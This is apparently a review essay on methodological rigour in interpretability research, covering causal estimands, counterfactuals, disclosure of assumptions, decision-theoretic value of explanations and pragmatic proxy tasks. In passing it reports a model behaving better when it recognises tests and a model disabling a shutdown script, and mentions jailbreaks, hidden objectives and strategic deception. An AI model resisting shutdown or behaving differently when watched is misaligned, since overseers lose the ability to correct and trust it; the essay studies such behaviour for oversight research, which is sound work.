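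Suppose the full network completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" with probability 0.8, and the circuit alone does so with probability 0.6. Suppose also that the remaining probability goes to the same other word in both cases. The divergence is then $0.8\ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.4) \approx 0.09$. Averaging this divergence over many prompts estimates the risk.

In this framework, the researcher has to declare what replaces the ablated activations as part of $\mu$, a choice the descriptive view left open. Méloux and colleagues don't say which replacement is correct either, and they admit that a researcher could choose the task on which a favoured explanation scores best. But once the researcher has fixed the task, which explanation is best becomes a factual question. Using fewer queries won't make the best explanation unique. If some explanation answers every query correctly, removing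 queries can only let more explanations tie with it.

They exempt exploratory work, studies of what people understand, and systems that have no fixed distribution of inputs. The last exemption could matter a lot for oversight, because users of a deployed model keep inventing new kinds of prompts, including *jailbreaks*, which are designed to get past a model's refusals.

### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues focus mainly on findings that fail to generalise in this way. They sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *causal ladder*, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their running example is a language model that refuses some requests. In the table, $h$ stands for the activations at one layer, $y$ for whether the model refuses, and $do(h:=\tilde h)$ for overwriting the activations with chosen values $\tilde h$.

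| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal, so that $p(y\mid h)\neq p(y)$? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it. |
| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change the refusal rate, so that $p(y\mid do(h:=\tilde h))\neq p(y)$? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks. |
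| Counterfactual | On one prompt $x_0$ that jailbroke the model, which $\tilde h$ would have made it refuse? | On this run, the intervention would have caused a refusal. | The same intervention would work on other prompts. |

Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on the next. Suppose an intervention raises the number of refusals on 100 prompts from 20 to 60. The model may refuse the original 20 and 40 more, or it may comply with those 20 and refuse 60 others. In a drug trial, nobody could tell which had happened, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't.

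### Which counterfactuals are out of reach

Anyone can check a counterfactual about how a network responds to a prompt by running the same prompt with and without the intervention. This casts doubt on the claim by Joshi and colleagues that such counterfactuals are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps. *Abduction* infers the hidden factors behind what happened, *action* changes the variable of interest, and *prediction* recomputes the outcome with the hidden factors unchanged. Joshi and colleagues apply this to a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have output if layer 5 had taken the values it takes for "The Colosseum is in". In their view, activation patching performs only the action step, because it lacks the structural model that the other two require.

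But the network itself can serve as that model, because its code specifies how each activation depends on earlier ones. Méloux and colleagues treat it this way. If the network always outputs its most probable word, the weights and the prompt determine the result, so researchers don't have to infer any hidden factors. Running the patched network is the prediction step.

Language models often choose their words at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute, and then the random draws are a hidden factor. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, show how to keep them fixed. They write the word at position $t$ as

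$$w_t = \arg\max_w\,\big[\ell_t(w) + U_t(w)\big],$$

where $\ell_t(w)$ is the model's score for word $w$ and $U_t(w)$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. Given the noise, the whole text is deterministic, so someone who has recorded the noise can change the model and replay it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a system that uses the same trick on prompts. It keeps the noise behind a piece of student writing, changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise to get a similar text of a different quality.

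If nobody recorded the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues draw values that are consistent with the observed text. This gives a range of possible answers that depends on how the software picks words. Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 0.2, "Yes" 0.4 and "Maybe" 0.4, and it outputs "Yes". An intervention would rule out "Maybe" and scale the other two up to 1/3 and 2/3. With Gumbel noise, the output would still have been "Yes", because "Yes" beat "No" the first time and the intervention raises both scores equally. Another method lays the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one where a random number lands. If the number was 0.25, it landed on "Yes" before the intervention (0.2 to 0.6) but would land on "No" after it (0 to 0.33). Both methods give the same probabilities before and after the intervention, so data on those probabilities can't show which method applies, but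 someone with access to the software could look it up.

These comparisons can reveal effects that an average would hide. For instance, Ravfogel and colleagues found that interventions aimed at gender also changed completions unrelated to gender.

Anyone who has kept the weights, the prompt and the random draws can therefore easily verify counterfactuals about activations, such as the claim that ablating certain components would have changed the output on a particular prompt. Joshi and colleagues treat this claim as needing evidence from the top rung of the causal ladder, but checking it takes only two runs.

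Other counterfactuals remain out of reach. Rerunning the network can't show what a user would have typed next if the model had refused, because the user is not part of the network. More importantly, people usually want to ask about concepts rather than activations, such as whether the model would have complied if it had not taken the request for fiction. To answer that by rerunning the model, someone has to decide which activations to overwrite and with what, and many changes could count as removing the impression that the request is fiction. Joshi and colleagues are right about this kind of counterfactual. They point out that nobody can test whether a model separates sentiment from topic without cases in which one changes and the other doesn't.

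In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactuals differently, as "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples". Such predictions depend on transport, meaning whether a finding holds for inputs other than those studied. A developer can check a single new prompt by running it, but cannot run in advance all the prompts a deployed model will receive.

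### Do published claims match their evidence?

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often a claim's wording goes beyond its evidence. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extract 186 claims from 50 papers and record the rungs of each claim's method and wording. The wording was on a higher rung than the method for 53.5% of the claims they could score. Typically, researchers had patched some activations and reported finding "the circuit". When seven models, including Opus, classified the same claims using a fixed prompt, the figures ranged from 34% to 66%. Opus's figure fell to 42%, so the original estimate of roughly half is very uncertain.

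The result also depends on what people mean by certain words. The coding instructions put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, so anyone who trains a probe and writes that the model encodes a concept is counted as overclaiming by two rungs. But Joshi and colleagues also provide a checklist for authors that puts "X encodes Y" on the association rung, where the same sentence would not be an overclaim. The instructions and the checklist also differ on swapping activations between inputs. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figure as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy, and it is better evidence that the field lacks an agreed vocabulary.

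Lin and Liu looked for stated assumptions in ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and *causal abstraction*, in which researchers propose a simple causal model of a task and search the network for parts that correspond to its variables. They distinguish validation from identification. A validation metric, such as a circuit's faithfulness, measures what changed when researchers intervened. Explaining why that change is evidence for one mechanism rather than another requires an identifying assumption.

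None of the ten papers had a section on identifying assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five used a validation metric in place of such assumptions, and another three did so in part. The other two kept validation and identification separate, and mainly critiqued existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the papers to support their argument, not at random, and one person coded them. Even in a random sample, finding no section on identifying assumptions in ten papers would be compatible with up to about a quarter of all papers having one.

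An extension to 30 papers adds less evidence than it appears to. Two coders again found no section on identifying assumptions, but they had only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where such a section could hardly appear. They agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions in just 57% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On whether a paper substituted a validation metric for assumptions, they agreed in 77% of cases, with a kappa of 0.43, and the total was 19 or 26 papers depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. Lin and Liu take the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but unclear categories or too little information in the abstracts could explain it just as well.

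### Assumptions by method, and a rule for disclosing them

The list of assumptions that Lin and Liu compiled is probably more useful than their counts.

| Method | Assumptions behind the causal claims |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components account for every causal pathway. Patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. The metric captures the behaviour of interest. |
| Sparse autoencoders | The directions are the model's own, not an arbitrary rotation of them. They do not break down into simpler ones. Each stands for one concept. Together they include everything causally relevant. |
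| Causal abstraction | The match between the network and the simple causal model survives interventions. The search found a real match, not a statistical artefact. |
| Probing with ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace. Ablation removes all of it. The change in behaviour reflects the concept. |

A researcher who patches a component and reports the average effect on a set of prompts needs few of these assumptions, because the researcher controls the intervention. Méloux and colleagues make this point, and add that the evidence does not establish whether the mechanism is located in that component. Some of the assumptions are also close to the conclusion they are used to support. For example, assuming that a circuit accounts for every causal pathway amounts to assuming that it is the whole mechanism.

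Stating an assumption is therefore not enough, and Lin and Liu's disclosure rule also asks authors to say how it could fail. Under the rule, authors would:

1. state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim or only an associational one;
2. name the identification strategy behind any causal claim;
3. list the identifying assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each;
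4. for each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what finding would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

The requirement to state assumptions is modelled on econometrics, where stated assumptions give critics something specific to challenge, though disputes about causal claims continue. Authors could avoid the requirement by describing their findings without causal language. Lin and Liu recognise that some authors might fill the section with boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that it has substance.

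### What authors would report, and what it would cost

Suppose a team overwrites the activations at one layer and finds that refusals rise from 20 to 60 out of 100 prompts. All three groups would ask what quantity the team estimated, what assumptions its claim requires and which other explanations remain possible. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues also ask which models and tasks the claim covers, and what the team varied to test its robustness, such as prompt templates or ablation values. Méloux and colleagues would add a measure of uncertainty, a comparison with null models and the error that remains in the best explanation. They think authors should be able to specify $\mu$, $\mathcal{E}$ and $D$ if asked, though they don't insist on the notation.

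They argue that these practices need not take much compute, even for large models. Methods used after training require no retraining. Some null models, such as a random rotation of the activations, require a single forward pass or less, and a bootstrap can reuse stored activations. With $B$ null models the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 are enough to get below 0.05 if the real network beats all of them.

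Evidence from interventions takes more work to gather because, as Joshi and colleagues note, it requires many experiments and people to annotate the outputs. The hardest requirement is to establish whether the evidence supports one explanation or several. Méloux and colleagues ask authors to do this, but they also say that future research is needed on when interpretability tasks are identifiable. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate redundant pathways. Most authors could probably write only that they do not know how many other explanations would fit the evidence equally well.

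## The view that an explanation should be measured by the decisions it improves

Several explanations of a network may fit the evidence equally well, but someone using them to make a decision has little reason to care about the differences unless they would lead to different choices. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) propose judging an explanation by how much it improves the recipient's decisions. On this view, a heat map is good for a doctor if the doctor treats patients better with it than without it. They later revised the paper for ICML, as Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026).

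In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman argues that researchers who want interpretability to be shown useful on concrete tasks never define a concrete task, although decision theory has long had a definition.

### What counts as a task

A *decision problem* consists of the possible states of the world, a prior probability for each state, the actions someone can choose, and a scoring rule $u(a,s)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Before acting, the decision-maker sees a *signal*, such as an X-ray or a model's prediction. A *decision task* also specifies how often each signal occurs with each state, which researchers estimate from cases where they know the true state.

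In one of the paper's examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. The score is 1 for a biopsy on a patient with the disease, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient, and $\epsilon$ for no biopsy. For illustration, suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and 30% of patients have the disease. With no further information, a biopsy scores 0.3 on average, so the best policy is never to order one, which scores 0.5.

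Suppose 40% of X-rays look suspicious, and 60% of those patients have the disease, compared with 10% of the rest. The best policy is to do a biopsy only when the X-ray looks suspicious, which scores $0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.5=0.54$. The X-ray is therefore worth 0.04. If only 45% of the patients with suspicious X-rays had the disease, the X-ray would be worth nothing, because it would never change the decision.

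In general, the best average score anyone can achieve with a signal $V$, and the best without one, are

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_V\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,S)\mid V\big]\Big],\qquad R_\varnothing=\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,S)\big].$$

The difference, $R_V-R_\varnothing$, is the *value of information*. To reach $R_V$, an agent has to know exactly how signals relate to states and always choose the best action.

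### Three values of an explanation

Hullman and colleagues define three estimands. Here $X$ is the input, $\hat Y^H$ is a person's own judgement, and $B$ and $B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$ are the average scores people get with and without the explanation.

| Estimand | Question | Formula | Biopsy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | How much could anyone gain from the information in the input? | $R_X-R_\varnothing$ | $0.54-0.50=0.04$ |
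| Human-complementary value | How much of that is missing from people's own judgements? | $R_{\hat Y^H\cup X}-R_{\hat Y^H}$ | $0.54-0.52=0.02$ |
| Behavioral value | How much better do people do when they get the explanation? | $B-B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$ | $0.53-0.52=0.01$ |

The last two rows are for a hypothetical doctor who recognises half of the suspicious X-rays alone and three quarters with a heat map. The heat map would then give her half of the improvement still available. But if it also led her to biopsy patients with normal X-rays, amounting to 10% of all patients, her score would fall to 0.49, which is worse than never doing a biopsy. The behavioral value would be $-0.03$.

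Only the behavioral value requires an experiment in which some people receive the explanation and others don't. Researchers can estimate the other two values beforehand and look for another task if they are small. Without those estimates, researchers who find no effect can't tell whether the explanation failed or the task gave it no room to improve decisions.

On real chest X-rays, with heart dysfunction as the disease and $\epsilon=0.5$, the theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. In another example, the task was to estimate a house's price from its age, number of bedrooms and building material. This information reduced an ideal agent's average error by 24.2 percentage points (95% interval 22.4 to 26.1). It reduced the error by only 9 points (8.1 to 9.9) when the agent already had a person's estimate of the price, because people's estimates contained much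 of the same information.

### An ideal agent gains nothing from most explanations

The formula for theoretic value doesn't mention the explanation. Hullman and colleagues justify this with a result they call Proposition 1 in the revised paper. It concerns explanations $Z=\mathcal{E}(X,\hat Y)$, which a method computes from the input $X$ and the model's prediction $\hat Y$. For an ideal agent who already has both,

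$$R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat Y}.$$

The proof relies on the fact that $x$ and $\hat y$ determine $z$, whatever the state of the world. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(s\mid x,\hat y,z)=\frac{p(z\mid x,\hat y,s)\;p(s\mid x,\hat y)}{p(z\mid x,\hat y)}=p(s\mid x,\hat y),$$

because both probabilities of $z$ equal 1. The explanation leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, so the best action stays the same too. The prediction is also redundant for this agent, because the model computes it from $X$.

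So, as Hullman points out, the upper limit on performance depends on the task, not the explanation method. SHAP scores and a randomly coloured heat map have the same theoretic value on the same task. Theoretic value can therefore help researchers choose a task, but they need behavioral value to compare methods.

People can still benefit from explanations because, unlike ideal agents, they may misread the input or choose badly even when they understand it. A heat map could help a doctor notice a shadow on an X-ray, or let her check whether the model relied on something she considers relevant. Hullman and colleagues add that someone with no knowledge of the subject can't make that check and would need more direct information, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

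### Heat maps for spotting fake reviews

The largest behavioral effect in their reanalysis comes from Lai and Tan's (2018) *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, in which online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. A simple linear classifier was right on 87% of the reviews, while workers without help were right on 51.1%, about the same as guessing. Workers who saw the classifier's prediction were right on 61.9%, and those who also saw a heat map of the ten words with the largest weights were right on 72.5%.

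In the reanalysis, heat maps raised accuracy by 0.10 over the prediction alone, and heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 0.07. Each group had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews. If all 1,600 judgements in each group were independent, the original figures would give a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.14 for the effect of real heat maps. The 0.03 advantage of real heat maps over random ones would have a margin of error of about 0.03. Both margins are probably too narrow, because judgements by the same worker tend to be alike.

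Most of the gain probably came from workers following the classifier more often, rather than from noticing when it was wrong. Workers shown real heat maps agreed with its prediction on 78.7% of reviews. Someone who agreed with it on a random 78.7% would be right $0.787\times0.87+0.213\times0.13\approx71\%$ of the time, close to the actual 72.5%. Workers who always followed the classifier would have scored 87%. Lai and Tan also found that telling workers about the classifier's accuracy, with no heat map, raised their own accuracy to 74.6%.

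The behavioral value correctly shows that heat maps helped on this task, but not why. If the classifier had been wrong more often than the workers, the same tendency to follow it would have done harm. Hullman suggests partly addressing this by asking people for their beliefs as well as their actions. In this experiment, workers could have stated the probability that each review was deceptive. Researchers could then have seen whether workers failed to learn from the explanation or learned from it but chose badly.

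Hullman and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Participants saw a model's prediction, and some also saw highlighted words, in some cases chosen by an expert. All the effects were near zero. People are generally good at recognising a positive review, so highlights had less to add than in the deception task.

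### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, which Hullman and colleagues mistakenly cite as "370 studies". On average, people with AI help scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (0.07 to 0.39). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

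These figures measure the effect of working with an AI, not the behavioral value of an explanation. The comparison between experiments with and without explanations comes closer to measuring that value, but those experiments may differ in other ways. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, ran an automated meta-analysis of more recent work on generative AI and found that people gained more from AI help when it came with explanations ($p=0.002$). They call this analysis exploratory and tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

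Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, estimated the behavioral value more directly by comparing people who got predictions with explanations to people who got predictions alone. The analysis covered 27 articles on classification tasks, though in some the only comparison group had no help at all. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, an average person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of people without one. Without the experiments at high risk of bias, the effect was 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15). The type of explanation made no significant difference.

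The average benefit of explanations is therefore probably small, at least on the tasks that researchers have chosen. Hullman and colleagues would judge that benefit against how much improvement those tasks allowed. An effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be disappointing if an ideal agent could gain a full standard deviation from the input, but respectable if it could gain only 0.1.

### An audit for toxic training data

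Hullman and colleagues also applied the framework to a simple version of an oversight question, whether a language model's training data contained toxic comments. They trained one model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then assigned each test prompt to one of the two at random. The judge saw the prompt, the text the model generated and, in some conditions, one to five sparse-autoencoder features with short descriptions. It then decided whether to flag the model, scoring 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one.

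The features raised accuracy by between 0.00 and 0.04, depending on how many the judge saw. But the judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, which had also written the descriptions of the features. The result is a behavioral value for Qwen3-14B, and extending it to people requires transport. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cautions against substituting language models for people. It cites a replication of 156 studies in which language models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. It recommends also collecting some human data and using it to correct the simulated results. A developer who planned to use Qwen3-14B as an automated auditor could apply the result more directly.

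Hullman argues that a study is almost impossible to interpret unless participants know the scoring rule and the prior. The audit's prompts gave the judge neither. They also asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful", which is not quite the same as asking whether its training data was. The prompt with features told Qwen3-14B to act as a security analyst, but the printed prompt without features did not, so that instruction could explain some of the difference in results.

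Even an effect of 0.04 on single-prompt accuracy could be useful, because a real auditor would usually judge a model from many prompts and needs that overall judgment to be accurate. Suppose the judge is right on 55% of prompts without features and 59% with them. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 prompts would be right about 84% of the time without features and 97% with them. In practice the errors would be correlated and the gain smaller.

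#### Whether Proposition 1 applies to the audit

The proof of Proposition 1 assumes that the input and the prediction determine the explanation. A sparse-autoencoder feature also depends on the model's weights $\theta$, so $z=\mathcal{E}(x,\hat y,\theta)$. This makes no difference when the question is whether a patient is ill and everyone uses the same model, because $\theta$ is then a constant. In the audit, however, the unknown state $s$ is a property of the weights, so $p(z\mid x,\hat y,s)$ can differ between states, and the last step of the proof fails.

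Suppose both models answer a prompt with the same harmless sentence, but a feature for insults is active only in the model trained on toxic comments. An ideal agent that sees only the prompt and the sentence has to guess, and scores 0.5. If it also sees whether the feature is active, it scores 1. The feature is therefore worth 0.5, although its value under Proposition 1 would be zero.

The formula for theoretic value, $R_X-R_\varnothing$, also fails. Prompts were assigned at random, so a prompt alone contains no information about which model received it, and the formula gives zero. The estimation method can hide this. Hullman and colleagues have to group similar inputs, because otherwise almost every input would be unique and the ideal agent could memorise the answers. They form these groups within groups of similar explanations, so an input's group reveals something about its explanation.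 The resulting estimate may still serve as an upper bound, but it can't show how much the features add to the prompt and the generated text.

We could rescue the proposition by giving the ideal agent the weights as well, since anyone with the weights and the prompt can compute the features. But people can't read weights, which is why they want features in the first place. Hullman's essay describes the ceiling both as the information in "the model's inputs and outputs" and as "the model's information". In an audit, these can be very different. An overseer deciding whether to demand access to a model's internals would want to know

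$$R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}-R_{X\cup\hat Y},$$

the value of the features to someone who already has the prompt and the output. This estimand fits easily into the framework, and in an audit nothing forces it to be zero.

### Known answers and chosen scores

Researchers can compute these values only for tasks where they know the right answers. They knew the answers in the audit because they had trained both models. For a deployed model that may have a hidden objective, nobody knows the answer, so researchers have to practise on models with planted flaws and assume that natural flaws leave similar traces.

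Someone also has to choose the scoring rule, and that choice can change the result. With the biopsy numbers above, the X-ray is worth 0.04 if skipping a biopsy scores 0.5, but 0.12 if it scores 0.3 and nothing if it scores 0.7. The 2025 version of the paper scored an unnecessary biopsy at −100, no biopsy at −10 and a justified biopsy at 0. Under that rule, a doctor should do a biopsy only if the probability of disease is above 90%, so the X-ray would again be worth nothing.

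When the right scoring rule is unclear, Hullman and colleagues suggest a worst-case analysis. A choice between two actions depends on a threshold, the probability at which the decision-maker should switch from one to the other. They compute the value of the information at every threshold from 0 to 1 and take the smallest. Taken literally, this always gives zero, because no evidence would change the decision at the extremes. An evaluator would have to restrict the analysis to a plausible range of thresholds, which again requires judgement. Hullman accepts that choosing a decision problem remains subjective, but argues that stating the problem precisely lets researchers trace conflicting results to particular differences between their tasks.

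Results from one task may not hold for another. In the two experiments with reviews, highlighted words had a sizeable effect when people judged whether reviews were deceptive and almost none when they judged whether reviews were positive. A developer who learns that certain features help auditors detect toxic training data can't assume that those features would also help detect sabotage.

Readers of Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* suggested reasons for wanting explanations that the score leaves out. A radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may want to review the model's reasons even if this does not improve accuracy. Another reader imagined an AI counsellor correctly predicting that a student would regret studying physics. If the explanation is that the physics department mistreats women, the student might enrol in protest, which would lower her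 score but reflect her values. Hullman replied that a full account of explanations should cover cases where the decision problem is misspecified, but that many researchers struggle to state their goals even for tasks where a score would be appropriate.

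## The case against formal estimands

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs formally stated estimands, for reasons that partly conflict. Pragmatic engineers, for example, already judge their work by concrete tasks and think that is rigorous enough. Others think the hard part of the work comes before any formalism.

### Engineers who want to see results

Pragmatic engineers consider a method proven when it beats simpler ones at a concrete task. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argues for this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) and explains why they stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They recommend starting from a real safety goal and measuring progress on a *proxy task*, an objective test that researchers can run on today's models. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written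 reasoning, and building something new only if those fail.

Their opening example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model from Anthropic. Its misbehaviour rate on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the plain vector.

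The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how well they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. Reconstruction improved, but the practical benefit of a smaller error was unclear. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team therefore tried the autoencoders on the practical task of detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, some of which used jailbreaks absent from the training prompts. They expected that a probe limited to a few interpretable features would not rely on accidental patterns and would work better on new jailbreaks.

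Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes on a small set of autoencoder features did almost as well on familiar prompts but fell behind on new ones. Even a linear probe on the whole reconstruction lost 0.04 to 0.05 on the new prompts, so the reconstruction lacked some of the relevant information.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 classification datasets to see what a practitioner would gain by adding autoencoder probes to five standard kinds of probe. For each dataset, they picked the probe with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. With ample data, an autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding autoencoder probes slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them also brought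 no average gain when data were scarce or one class was rare.

Steering has fared no better against simple alternatives. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tried to steer four language models towards chosen topics, using 210 open-ended prompts that made this easy. Interpretability methods worked for some features and models but often made the text less coherent, and prompting the model worked better.

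But a good score can mislead as easily as a good-looking heat map. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues reply to pragmatists that a benchmark of usefulness can still produce spurious findings ("dead salmons") if it has no null model or measure of uncertainty. In the fake-review experiment, highlighting random words produced most of the gain that real highlights did. A strong baseline gives some of the same protection, but finding one takes effort. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* acknowledges that, in the work on the 113 datasets, promising results for autoencoders repeatedly misled the researchers until they found better baselines and the gains disappeared.

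Some of the 8% in the Sonnet result might be due to the size of the push, since a large enough push in any direction might make a model misbehave more often. Steering along random directions with vectors of the same size would show how much. Even with that control, the vector must remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested, and change nothing else that matters, for 8% to be a good estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it believed the tests were real. The 3,850 new prompts behind Smith's 0.999 contained only two new jailbreaks, so they are closer to a sample of two as evidence about jailbreaks that nobody has written yet.

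Joshi and colleagues add that success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that predict equal success on the proxy but failure on the goal. For example, in its own study of shutdown, the DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, and its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt said that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The experiment was easy to run and useful, but a model that had a real tendency to resist shutdown and gave way only to a firm order would also have complied.

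Joshi and colleagues also say that identifiability makes the failure of autoencoder probes under new conditions predictable. This is easier to say in hindsight, since Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Even after seeing the results, they weren't sure whether a perfect autoencoder should have done better than the linear probe. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoders may have missed the right ones. The linear probe, which had no guarantee of identifiability, performed almost perfectly.

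In practice, the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Kantamneni and colleagues effectively define an estimand without calling it one: the average change in test performance for someone who chooses probes by validation score and adds autoencoder probes to the options. They also report 95% intervals. The main remaining dispute is whether success on a given proxy will carry over to the real goal, and the DeepMind team worries about that too. Their example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

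### Realists, and the appeal to simplicity

Mechanistic realists think that a trained network implements a particular algorithm, which researchers discover rather than choose. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that a network that generalises contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour. The paper calls the ideal statement of this explanation the *ur-explanation*. To be *explanatorily faithful*, an explanation must match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, so the activations $\mathbf{s}_i$ it predicts at each layer $i$ must be close to the actual activations $\mathbf{x}_i$.

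They support this with a version of the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. Satellite navigation relies on the theory of relativity, and its success would be an astonishing coincidence if the theory were far from true. Neural networks also predict unseen cases accurately, which would be just as astonishing if nothing inside them corresponded to real structure in the world. A realist could therefore object that Méloux and colleagues, by letting researchers define the task, treat something to be discovered as a matter of preference.

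The argument makes it likely that there is something to find, but several candidate algorithms might each account for a network's success. Méloux and colleagues say they don't need to reject realism, because a realist also needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) themselves begin *Evaluating Explanations* with a case where two groups gave apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model. They also accept that interpreting a network requires choosing a level of precision and a way to measure it, which is close to choosing $D$, the measure of error. A realist can hold that the algorithm is a fact and the level of detail a choice, which leaves little disagreement between the two sides.

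When the evidence leaves several candidates, scientists often prefer the simplest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a dozen *explanatory virtues*, properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. One of the most important is being *hard to vary*, which they define using the score

$$hv(E)=\log \mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E).$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data, and $k(E)$ is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. Suppose we measure both terms in bits and add an exception that takes 20 bits to state. If the exception makes the data about 1,000 times more probable, it raises the accuracy term by about 10 bits, so the score falls by about 10 bits overall.

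Two very different explanations can both pass this test, though, because it compares each one only with its close neighbours. The result also depends on whether we measure complexity by the number of entities in an explanation, the number of bits needed to describe it, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the right measure for interpretability is an open question. The choice matters in practice because judging sparse autoencoders by description length instead of the number of active features avoids some unwanted splitting of one feature into several.

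In the framework of Méloux and colleagues, simplicity is a legitimate way to restrict the class of explanations or weight its members, but it doesn't always single out one explanation and can even favour a wrong one. Suppose a network computes the same result in two identical components and passes on the larger of their outputs. An explanation that mentions only the first component is exactly as simple as one that mentions only the second, and both are simpler than the correct explanation, which includes both components. Removing either component alone doesn't change the network's output, so a researcher has to remove both to see that the network relies on them.

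The approach that Ayonrinde and Jaburi find most promising, *compact proofs*, is itself very formal. Researchers turn an explanation into a mathematical proof of a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A better explanation gives a shorter proof and a bound closer to the model's actual accuracy. Nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds this way for much larger models.

### Sceptics about variables

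Someone who reports that a component makes a model truthful could mean that the model makes no false statements, never contradicts its own internal estimates, or admits when it is unsure. Sceptics about variables argue that causal inference can begin only after someone has chosen between such definitions, and that its mathematics cannot show that the choice was good. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask whether obesity causes death. The question has no clear answer until someone specifies how people gain or lose the weight, because diet, surgery and illness have different effects of their own. A precise intervention, such as overwriting a single activation, doesn't solve the problem if nobody has checked that the activation represents truthfulness.

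Researchers who let an algorithm find the variables still influence the result through the assumptions of the method they choose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse and linear. Joshi and colleagues agree that human supervision enters every method somewhere.

The sceptics recommend fieldwork like John Snow's. In 1854 he traced cholera to drinking water by going door to door to find out which company supplied each household. An interpretability researcher following his example would define each variable in plain language, have a language model label texts by that definition, and have people check a sample of the labels. The researcher would then publish the whole labelling procedure, which the sceptics consider more important than publishing code.

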